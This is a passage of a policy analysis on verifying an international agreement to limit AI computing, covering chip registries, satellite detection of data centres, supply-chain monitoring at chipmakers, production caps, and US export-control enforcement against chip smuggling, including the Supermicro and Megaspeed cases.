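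The estimate depends heavily on which chip is assumed. Assuming that the 170 megawatts of equipment was running H100s would have given at least 120,000 of them, 50 percent more than the estimate based on sales data. Even with the sales data, the 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty inspector couldn't accept an error of that size, since the gap equals more than 6,500 clusters at the 16-chip limit.

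The method was much better at finding a site. Huawei's contractors began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building began operating in June 2025, so a government watching the area would have had about 20 months' warning. But Horinger was an easy case, because Huawei and local officials had published information about the project. A government hiding a data centre would publish nothing and might disguise the cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several verification methods, and the Horinger study supports using them that way.

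The study also shows how many chips have yet to be located. By August 2026, Horinger had used about 11 percent of the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March. After a broad search of Chinese data centres, Cottier and Bye thought only two others were likely to match or slightly exceed it.

### Registering chips one by one

Inspectors could avoid much of this estimation if they had a record of every chip. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a plan for verifying limits on large training runs. Under the plan, chips occasionally save snapshots of the models they train, and developers keep records that explain those snapshots. This works only if nobody can build up a stock of chips unknown to inspectors, so Shavit also proposed that governments monitor the chip supply chain and track who owns the chips.

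*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed an international registry of AI chips. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would have to report every transfer, and each chip could carry a unique identifier. The factory would create an entry for each chip it made, each sale would update the listed owner, and certified destruction would close the entry. National agencies or an international body could keep the registry.

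Resales and intermediaries make it difficult to trace who owns existing chips. Most NVIDIA servers reach their owners through companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which assemble or sell them, so NVIDIA's own records may end with the server maker. An agency would need records from each company that handled the chips, including dealers in used equipment and firms that no longer exist.

To audit the registry, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras, as MIRI suggests. They could also check a random sample of the serial numbers registered at each site. If 1 percent of those chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The same sample size would work equally well for a site with 10,000 chips or 100,000. But this check would not reveal chips that were never registered, because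 the sample is drawn from the registry.

The register in Article V of the treaty texts lists only covered clusters, and governments would update it every 90 days instead of at each sale. But it also includes the clusters' networking equipment, and inspectors need this information to judge what a cluster could train.

The November agreement would bring the two approaches closer together over time, since it would also track new chips from the factory onward. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI. Older chips in small sets would remain the main gap in tracking.

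### Whether the old chips will soon stop mattering

If the number of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips that exist today will make up only 6 percent of the total in three years. One could therefore argue that governments should register only new chips.

Scher and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Suppose governments in 2025 had missed 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of the world's 20 million. If the total later grew to 200 million, the missing chips would be only 0.1 percent of it. They could still complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and a half if brought together in one place.

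The reply is sound, but an owner without access to spare parts or replacements would gradually lose capacity, since Epoch assumes that AI chips typically stay in service for three to six years. A hidden stock would be most dangerous in the first few years of an agreement, when the register would also be least complete.

### How much a complete ledger would prove

If chipmakers shared their production records, inspectors could calculate how many chips were missing by subtracting those that owners had registered or destroyed from the number ever made. These records would make the count far more accurate than Epoch's estimates, most of which have a twofold range. But with 40 million H100-equivalents in the world, records that were 99.9 percent complete would still leave 40,000 unaccounted for.

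The subtraction can't show whether those 40,000 chips are in one place. A single site with 40,000 H100s would draw more than 50 megawatts, and satellites or electricity records would probably reveal it. If the owners had divided the chips into 2,500 sets of 16, no set would attract attention, and each would need two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. Sales records and power data together could therefore give governments reasonable confidence that nobody was hiding a very large data centre, but they could not rule out a cluster of several hundred chips, which could finish the same run in a few weeks.

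A count of chips also doesn't establish what they are being used for. The rooftop fans at Horinger would turn the same way whether the chips below were training a prohibited model or running one that answers customers' questions.

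## What chipmakers and their suppliers would have to do

New chips are much easier to track than old ones, because inspectors can start at the factory. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a few plants make nearly all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and machines these plants need. Article VI of both treaty texts depends on this concentration. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the start of fabrication until its owner installed it in a declared facility.

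A factory without working monitoring would have to stop making AI chips until the technical agency approved its arrangements. Article V gives governments 120 days to consolidate existing chips, but Article VI has no transition period. Read literally, Article VI would stop AI chip production worldwide on the day the agreement took effect, unless inspectors were already in place at the main factories. Epoch AI estimates that a factory makes an AI chip's processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so a sudden halt would leave about four months' worth of chips partly built.

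### From design to installation

| Step | Main companies | What the November agreement would require |
|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, Huawei | No research into faster or more efficient AI chips (Article VIII) |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, for the most advanced lithography | American and Chinese approval of each sale |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC; Samsung on a smaller scale; SMIC for Huawei | Monitoring from the start of fabrication, or a halt |
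| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Monitoring of fabrication |
| Packaging and testing | Mostly TSMC | Monitoring of both steps |
| Server assembly | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo | Monitoring of assembly, and approval of each transfer |
| Installation | Cloud companies and other owners | Tracking until the chip is in a declared facility |

NVIDIA designs its chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, etches the processors onto silicon wafers. Inspectors would begin counting at TSMC, although this is one of the harder places to do it, partly because its advanced plants also make processors for phones and laptops. The four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues say inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by features such as their large high-bandwidth memory. But TSMC attaches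 the memory later, so inspectors in the fabrication plant would have to compare each processor with its design.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of fast memory chips that sit next to the processor. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* shows an H100 with six stacks, five of which are active in the standard versions. Each AI chip model needs a fixed number of stacks, so inspectors could compare the memory makers' deliveries with the number of finished AI chips. A large discrepancy would suggest that someone was building AI chips elsewhere.

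TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. The four big designers used over 90 percent of the capacity for TSMC's main packaging method in 2025, and over 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory by value. Nearly everything on the packaging line is therefore an AI chip, which makes packaging the best place to count them.

A dishonest manufacturer could falsely record that working chips had failed their tests, then sell them secretly. Article V requires supervised destruction of chips that fail, but inspectors would also need to watch the tests.

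The finished chips go to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, and sometimes on to a distributor. Every handover would need authorisation and 14 days' notice, though the agency would normally approve sales within and between member states. A chip that passes through four companies could need four approvals. The companies could presumably file the notices together, but neither draft provides for this.

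Google's TPUs change hands less often than NVIDIA's chips, because Google mainly installs them in its own data centres. Broadcom, an American company that helps design the TPU, would need approval to deliver the chips to Google, and there might be no later sale to check. This could make TPUs easier to track.

Two articles conflict over where new chips can go. Article V lets owners keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, but Article VI requires all new AI chips to be tracked "until they are installed in declared CCCs" (covered chip clusters). A laboratory could therefore keep the eight H100s it already had but might not be able to buy eight new ones for the same room. Barnett describes the stricter version, in which only monitored data centres receive new chips. On that reading, the allowance for small owners would disappear as their hardware wore out.

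Chipmakers would also have to help find chips they had already sold. Appendix D of the November agreement calls for sales records covering "the previous few years" from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Huawei, smaller firms such as Cerebras and Groq, and the server makers. Domestic authorities would receive complete records and compare them with owners' declarations. International inspectors might check only samples, which would partly protect customer lists. Scher and colleagues expect the records to also help expose secret government projects, since even a classified programme probably bought its chips through ordinary suppliers.

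### Stricter rules for the machines

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Both treaty texts regulate sales of such equipment more strictly than sales of chips, and neither presumes approval, even for sales between members. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for many. They worry that a country could join the agreement, build its own supply chain and then withdraw.

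The September draft bases the decision to allow a sale on an assessment of the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The November agreement also requires consensus on the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. China could therefore stop ASML from delivering a machine to TSMC in Taiwan or Arizona, and the United States could stop a delivery to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Both countries would have commercial and military reasons, unrelated to superintelligence, to block such deliveries.

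The plan relies on inspecting factories in Taiwan, but China claims the island as its territory and is unlikely to accept Taiwan's government as a party to a treaty. Article VI makes no provision for this, so TSMC's Taiwanese plants would need a separate arrangement before production monitoring could begin.

The veto's scope is also unclear. It applies to equipment used to make AI chips, while equipment for other advanced chips moves freely between members. One EUV machine can make both. If TSMC ordered a machine for phone processors, ASML could apparently deliver it without approval, and TSMC could later use it for AI chips. Inspectors at the factory would probably notice, but by then TSMC would have the extra capacity. Requiring approval for every EUV machine would close this gap, but it would also give two governments control over the expansion of the whole advanced chip industry.

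### Is the supply chain narrow enough?

NVIDIA still had about 70 percent of the AI chip market in spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, but competitors were gaining. Servers using custom chips, which companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own workloads, were expected to make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments that year. Custom chip shipments were growing nearly three times as fast as shipments of GPUs sold on the open market.

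Google's TPUs are the most important of these chips. At the growth rate reported by Epoch AI, manufacturers added nearly 9 million H100-equivalents of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million of those as TPUs, a little under a quarter of the total.

TSMC also makes almost all the custom chips, so more designers do not mean more factories. It accounts for about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which would give inspectors more sites to visit without adding to the number of companies they deal with.

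China is the main exception. Huawei's Ascend chips accounted for about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Huawei developed a separate manufacturing chain after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and SMIC now makes processors for Huawei without EUV machines. Outsiders can only estimate the output. Cottier and Bye's figures for the Horinger data centre imply that Huawei had sold roughly 950,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026.

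Watching TSMC, ASML and the three big memory makers would miss China's separate supply chain. Inspectors could visit SMIC and the companies that package Huawei's chips if China joined the agreement. Otherwise, the largest country outside the agreement would already have a working AI chip industry. The claim that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor therefore depends on China joining, which the November agreement assumes from the start.

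The best checkpoint for AI chips is the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Inspectors who concentrated there would count NVIDIA's data-centre chips and Google's TPUs but could overlook some other AI chips. Cerebras and Groq have designed chips that keep their working data on the processor and need no high-bandwidth memory, and gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined whether eight proposed agreements could be enforced. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, and considered only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. They judge that governments could monitor production today and could halt it if monitoring failed. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible because it would be too large and complex. This becomes less certain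 as algorithms improve and weaker chips become dangerous, because simpler factories can make weaker chips. But even a simple factory is easier to find than a hidden room of chips, so they expect the search for existing hardware to fail before the monitoring of production does.

A chip could still disappear between the factory and the data centre. If one in a thousand of the TPUs Broadcom shipped that quarter had gone missing, the loss would have been 800 chips, equivalent to about 2,000 H100s. Anyone who assembled them in one place could complete a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Inspectors would have to track chips with an error rate well below 0.1 percent, and the structure of the industry alone doesn't show whether they could.

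### How inspectors could verify what a factory makes

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several options for chip factories. Governments could watch for the construction of new plants, restrict EUV machines and silicon wafers, and send inspectors to confirm that a plant makes only authorised designs or stays below a maximum output. They could also use satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a plant has shut down.

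Arms control offers a partial model. For 13 years, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections of plants that had made them. Inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to monitor because a few hundred would fit in a van and because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can tell from the outside what a chip does.

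A count in H100-equivalents is accurate only if the chips perform as their makers claim. If a manufacturer sold a chip rated at half its real speed, the register would record only half its capacity. Inspectors would need to test samples or compare the finished circuits with the approved design.

Checking every chip in detail is too expensive. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) compares methods for finding hidden modifications. Basic electrical tests are quick and cheap but miss sophisticated changes that don't affect a chip's normal behaviour. X-ray scans, or removing a chip's layers one at a time, give strong evidence but are slow, and removing the layers destroys the chip. The paper proposes screening most devices automatically by their power use and examining only suspicious ones in detail. Its example is a set of small controllers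 in a drone. AI chips are far more complex, so the approach would need separate testing on them.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues at the University of Oxford, 2026) surveys the available techniques for verifying chip manufacturing and finds none sufficient by itself. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. Neutral third parties would do the verification, and factories would share data in ways that protected their trade secrets. TSMC makes chips for competing companies, so it would have good reason to insist on such protection from American and Chinese inspectors.

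*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes stricter manufacturing controls for security processors that could enforce an agreement from inside a chip. An international body could lock manufacturing machines to one approved design, keep staff on site and have a different organisation test random samples. To insert a hidden weakness, an attacker would have to compromise several machines, manipulate the random selection and hope the final tests missed the altered chips.

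Counting new chips doesn't require all of this, because a secret weakness in a chip doesn't change how many chips exist. Such a weakness matters much more if governments rely on built-in features to report a chip's location or use. Manufacturers already have some of what a count would need. SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, promotes digital records that follow a device from the raw wafer onwards, with cryptographic signatures to prevent substitution. An agency could build on these records, but they are meant to help companies detect counterfeits, and a company trying to deceive inspectors would control much of the data.

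### The production cap

Article VI of the November agreement allows the Executive Council to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The September draft has no such cap. The limit should allow the replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications", while preventing a country from accumulating hardware it could use after leaving the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found production caps in only two, although six would track production.

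A cap based on replacement would cut production sharply at first, because most AI chips are new. Suppose chips last four years and the world's computing capacity had been growing 2.5-fold a year. In the first year of the cap, owners would need to replace only the chips made three to four years before it began, whose capacity would equal about 6 percent of what manufacturers had produced in the year before the cap. The figure would rise to 16 percent in the second year, 40 percent in the third and 100 percent in the fourth, when the chips made in the year before the cap wore out.

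Manufacturers would have to idle most of their AI production lines for about three years and then restart them. Idle lines are the "excess chip production capacity" that the paragraph is meant to prevent. A government that expelled the inspectors could restart the lines and have its first new chips about four months later, if it had the memory and other parts. The cap limits output but leaves the factories in place, so preventing excess capacity would depend more on the rules on machines and on decommissioning.

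The paragraph also doesn't specify the unit for the quota. If the council counted chips, manufacturers could use their quota for the fastest existing model, and one B200 GPU has more than twice the capacity of an H100. Counting total processing performance (TPP) would prevent this. The text also doesn't explain how the council would divide the quota between companies. NVIDIA and Huawei would compete for shares of a fixed total, and each could expect its own government to use its veto.

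### No better chips

Article VIII restricts research on designing faster or more efficient AI chips and on improving the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components. Manufacturers could keep making existing designs.

The chip limit already adjusts for faster chips. Scher and colleagues are more worried about concealment, since a data centre with more efficient chips needs less electricity. Leading chips have become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI. After five more years at that rate, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 2.6 megawatts instead of 14. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. Research could also produce simpler ways to make chips, which would undo the concentration of chipmaking that Article VI relies on.

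The restriction would end NVIDIA's business model, which depends on customers replacing its chips with newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that the company's revenue from AI computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Customers buy new chips long before the old ones fail because each generation does more computation per dollar. The H100 cost six times as much as NVIDIA's leading chip of 2016 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Without new designs, most customers would have no reason to replace a chip until it broke.

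Broadcom's future depends more on chips that do not exist yet. It expected $21.7 billion in AI chip revenue for the last quarter of its 2026 financial year (Constellation Research, *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*). In April it extended its partnership with Google with a long-term agreement on future TPU generations (City AM, *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*). OpenAI is preparing a second chip with Broadcom and planning a third (Channel Insider, *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia*, citing CNBC). Article VIII would probably forbid engineers from finishing any of these designs that improved on existing chips.

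Investors would lose money too. Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* puts the first round of financing at $35 billion, for a one-gigawatt project. At the power use of an H100 data centre, 20 gigawatts would power about 14 million chips. A strict production cap would prevent the companies from building most of this capacity, and Article VI does not mention compensation.

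The line between restricted and permitted work is sometimes hard to draw. Article VIII restricts research and design but not the manufacture of completed designs. NVIDIA could presumably still produce a chip it had designed but not released, so chipmakers would have a strong incentive to finish as many designs as possible before the agreement took effect. The November text is narrower than the September draft but still restricts the design of any better AI chip, which would seem to include chips made only for running existing models.

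The ban on better fabrication would affect many products besides AI chips, because the same advances also improve phones and laptops. AI accounted for about an eighth of advanced wafers in 2025, so most of the lost progress would be in other products unless a future annex defined "AI-relevant" narrowly. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring AI chip production would have "relatively small spillover effects", which seems right for inspections but not for the fabrication ban.

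Scher and colleagues estimate that the most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. They suggest monitoring companies instead of individuals, since a small group that left TSMC could not build its own factory. This makes hardware research easier to control than research on algorithms, which needs only a few people and some computers.

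### Countries outside the agreement

Members could not normally sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that refused to join. Exports of other advanced chips, defined broadly as any made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, would need authorisation. Manufacturers have used such technology since about 2011, so if a large country stayed out, members would have to approve and track exports of ordinary processors to it. The drafts don't specify whether exporting a phone that contains such a processor would also need authorisation.

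In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI argues that this denial would let the agreement work even if some countries didn't join. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control advanced chip design, fabrication, memory and lithography. Outsiders could not realistically build their own supply chain, and the chips they already had would wear out. They could rent computing from members only under supervision. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with costs, while those that stayed out would face sanctions, import bans on their AI services and possibly sabotage.

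The hardware part of this argument is persuasive if the right countries join. South Korea has two of the three big memory makers, the Netherlands has ASML, and TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan. Any of the three could damage the plan by staying out, though the November agreement would not give them a veto. MIRI says countries with very large numbers of AI chips must also be members.

The argument is weaker on algorithms. MIRI concedes that research in countries outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in computing, but expects this to take a country with little computing power many years. Estimates by its own staff suggest it could happen much sooner. Under the assumptions behind the 16-chip limit, 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, a sixteenth of the computation used in the largest training runs of 2025. Barnett cites rates of algorithmic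 progress from threefold to 60-fold a year. Progress would close that gap in two and a half years at the lowest rate and in about eight months at the highest.

Chips wearing out would not necessarily solve the problem either. If an outside country lost nine-tenths of its chips over four years while its AI methods became three times as efficient each year, the remaining tenth could do about eight times as much as the whole stock could at the start. Smuggled chips would add to this. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

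These calculations probably overstate the danger from a small, isolated country. The measured rates come from a worldwide industry with huge numbers of chips for experiments, and MIRI did not consider the largest models of 2025 dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Still, denying chips to outsiders mainly delays them. For the agreement to hold for decades, its members would also have to keep skilled researchers from moving abroad and stop outside research programmes, by sabotage or force if necessary. Those measures depend much more on intelligence services and political resolve than on control of factories.

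### Ending AI chip production

Scher and colleagues considered a simpler rule, a complete ban on making AI chips, for use if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. There would be no new chips to go missing, and inspectors would only have to confirm that factories had closed or were making other products.

A production ban would do limited harm to the wider chip industry, because the big AI chip designers use only an eighth of advanced wafers. TSMC's fabrication plants could keep making processors for phones and computers. The losses would fall mainly on chip designers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, whose market was worth about $35 billion in 2025. Permanently closing the packaging and memory lines would lengthen breakout time more than a cap that left them idle.

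The main harm would come later, as existing chips wore out. If they last three to six years, most of today's AI computing would be gone within about six years, along with the chatbots, medical tools and other services that run on it. Scher and colleagues prefer monitoring because it preserves these uses and gives countries a reason to join, since members could keep making and using chips. A ban would remove that incentive, and governments would still have to find and monitor some 40 million H100-equivalents until the last of them failed.

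## What export controls have shown about tracking chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its enforcement of these rules is the closest thing to a trial of chip tracking. It tests only part of MIRI's proposal. The US government polices the exports alone, mostly in other countries and often against the buyer's wishes, and Chinese law doesn't stop dealers in China from selling the chips. Nobody inspects chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the United States and China would each enforce the agreement's rules at home, and inspectors would have a right to visit declared sites.

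### How many chips smugglers have moved

MIRI estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. Newer estimates are of the same order of magnitude and no more precise.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, but the figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures, which CNAS considers unreliable, implied a total of about 100,000 H100s.

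Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. For the export side, Epoch added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and unreported cases. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each handled, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

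| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as reported by Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates support each other less than they seem to, because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch based its model of the Chinese market on CNAS's model.

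Most of the uncertainty comes from cases that nobody has detected. The allegations in Epoch's list add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If they covered 80 percent of all smuggling, the total would be about 350,000, and if they covered 10 percent, it would be 2.8 million. Neither total is discounted for false allegations. Epoch considers 25 percent most likely, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two large cases make up nine-tenths of the list, although reporters in China found many dealers who sold a few dozen chips at a time. A treaty agency would have the same difficulty, because it could not infer from the violations it found how many it had missed.

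Customs records are a separate way to look for smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though misclassified goods could account for some of it.

Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips equals about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If smugglers brought all of these chips together, they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour.

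### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun and Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over about $2.5 billion of servers with NVIDIA chips (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors say the three sold the servers to a front company, which had most of them sent on to China.

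The indictment alleges that the defendants diverted $510 million of servers in about three weeks in the spring of 2025, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. At the prices and chip types that Epoch assumes for the whole scheme, that is roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run at MIRI's Strict Threshold in about ten hours. Prosecutors announced the charges ten months later.

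Inspections had not stopped the scheme. When Supermicro's compliance staff planned a visit, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Conventional detective work exposed the deception. A Reuters report by Singh, Freifeld and Nellis describes surveillance video of workers moving labels from real servers to the replicas, and prosecutors also describe what the defendants discussed on encrypted messaging apps. The front company was itself suspicious because it had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Epoch AI notes that BIS, the US export control agency, had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the indictment became public, so officials acted sooner than the ten months suggest.

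An inspector who only reads serial numbers off labels can therefore count replicas as real machines. Switching on a random sample would have revealed the replicas, and verifying each chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it would have been better. The treaty texts require registers of serial numbers "where available", but these registers would not be enough without such tests.

The second large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch. NVIDIA found servers with only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, about 50,000 fewer than it had imported.

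NVIDIA's Jensen Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a partial explanation on 3 December 2026. Servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). But Megaspeed blocked some inspections, and Huang said NVIDIA "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". NVIDIA then stopped selling to the company. Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and NVIDIA and the Justice Department are still investigating.

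In this case, comparing purchases with installed hardware, as a chip register would, identified the owner and the size of the discrepancy, which was the most it could show. But NVIDIA, as a supplier, had no right to open the boxes and could only refuse further sales.

At the same hearing, Huang conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a long supply chain in which NVIDIA's direct customers resell to others, who may resell again. Other alleged schemes have sent chips through third countries. *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia) describes an attempt to buy chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand.

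### A small agency and the methods it could use

BIS enforces the export rules for AI chips and for all other products with both civilian and military uses. Its budget was $191 million in 2025. About $55 million of that went to enforcing export controls, according to CNAS, while the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for BIS for 2026 and $450 million for 2027.

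According to Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the larger budget still leaves BIS short of staff and modern technology. The report therefore recommends methods that private companies could carry out and that governments could introduce within about a year. Exporters could do the checks themselves, or BIS could accredit independent auditors to do them, although no accreditation system exists yet.

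| What the check establishes | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | On-site inspection | Expensive, so best kept for high-risk exports |
| Where the chips are | Live video tour directed by an auditor | The owner could stage it or use AI-generated video |
| Where the chips are | Timing the chips' replies to trusted servers | Little information before the chips are installed |
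| Who the buyer is | Searching company records for hidden owners | Works before the sale, not afterwards |
| What the chips are for | Comparing the buyer's stated purpose with its known business | Doesn't measure what the chips compute |

Avellar suggests using the methods together, with timing as the routine check and a video tour or a visit when something looks wrong. A method can be useful even if smugglers can defeat it, because it raises their costs. That standard suits export controls, which succeed if they slow China's AI developers down, but it is too low for a treaty, because one hidden stock of chips could be enough for a forbidden training run. The IAPS report suggests that governments could later adapt these methods to international AI agreements, and that export enforcement would be a good place to test them.

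Informants are another source of evidence. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give people who report illegal exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

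The bill copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. CNAS calculates that informants in that programme have helped bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Rewards could work well against chip smuggling because large schemes need many helpers. In the Supermicro case, for example, people had to build, store and label thousands of fake servers. Rewards may work less well against a laboratory that keeps 20 unreported chips, because hardly anyone else needs to be involved.

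### Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

Location verification by timing works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Without the signature, any computer near the server could answer in the chip's place.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the signal covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. It is probably much closer than 1,500 kilometres, since signals in optical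 fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and networks add delays.

A slow reply proves far less, because congestion can also delay it. A chip that takes 20 milliseconds to answer could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, which includes Hainan, or it could be in the next street. Owners can slow a reply down, but they can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. So an honest owner with a good connection can show that a chip is near the server, while a smuggler in China can't, unless somebody has extracted the chip's key and uses it to answer from near the server.

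The method can locate a chip only when it is switched on and connected to the internet, so it cannot locate chips in shipping containers, in warehouses or on networks without internet access. Avellar acknowledges this gap for shipping and storage, which is when a smuggler would most likely move the chips. The gap is more serious given Huang's testimony about boxes, because a chip that has not replied for two months may be waiting for installation. An agency could set a deadline for the first reply and send an inspector when an owner missed it, but it would need enough inspectors to check the innocent delays too.

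### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, saying the necessary technology already existed. The bill made little progress until the Supermicro indictment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, one week after the arrests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

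Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have a year from the law's enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department could choose software, a hardware feature, or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and using techniques already feasible when the law is enacted.

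This flexibility could allow a weak system. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the Supermicro replicas support this criticism. Rehman also objects that the bill's deadlines are longer than they were in the original version.

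By July the bill was one of three chip measures in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), an item posted by Senator Jim Banks's office. The other two would restrict sales rather than track chips after sale. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including ASML's.

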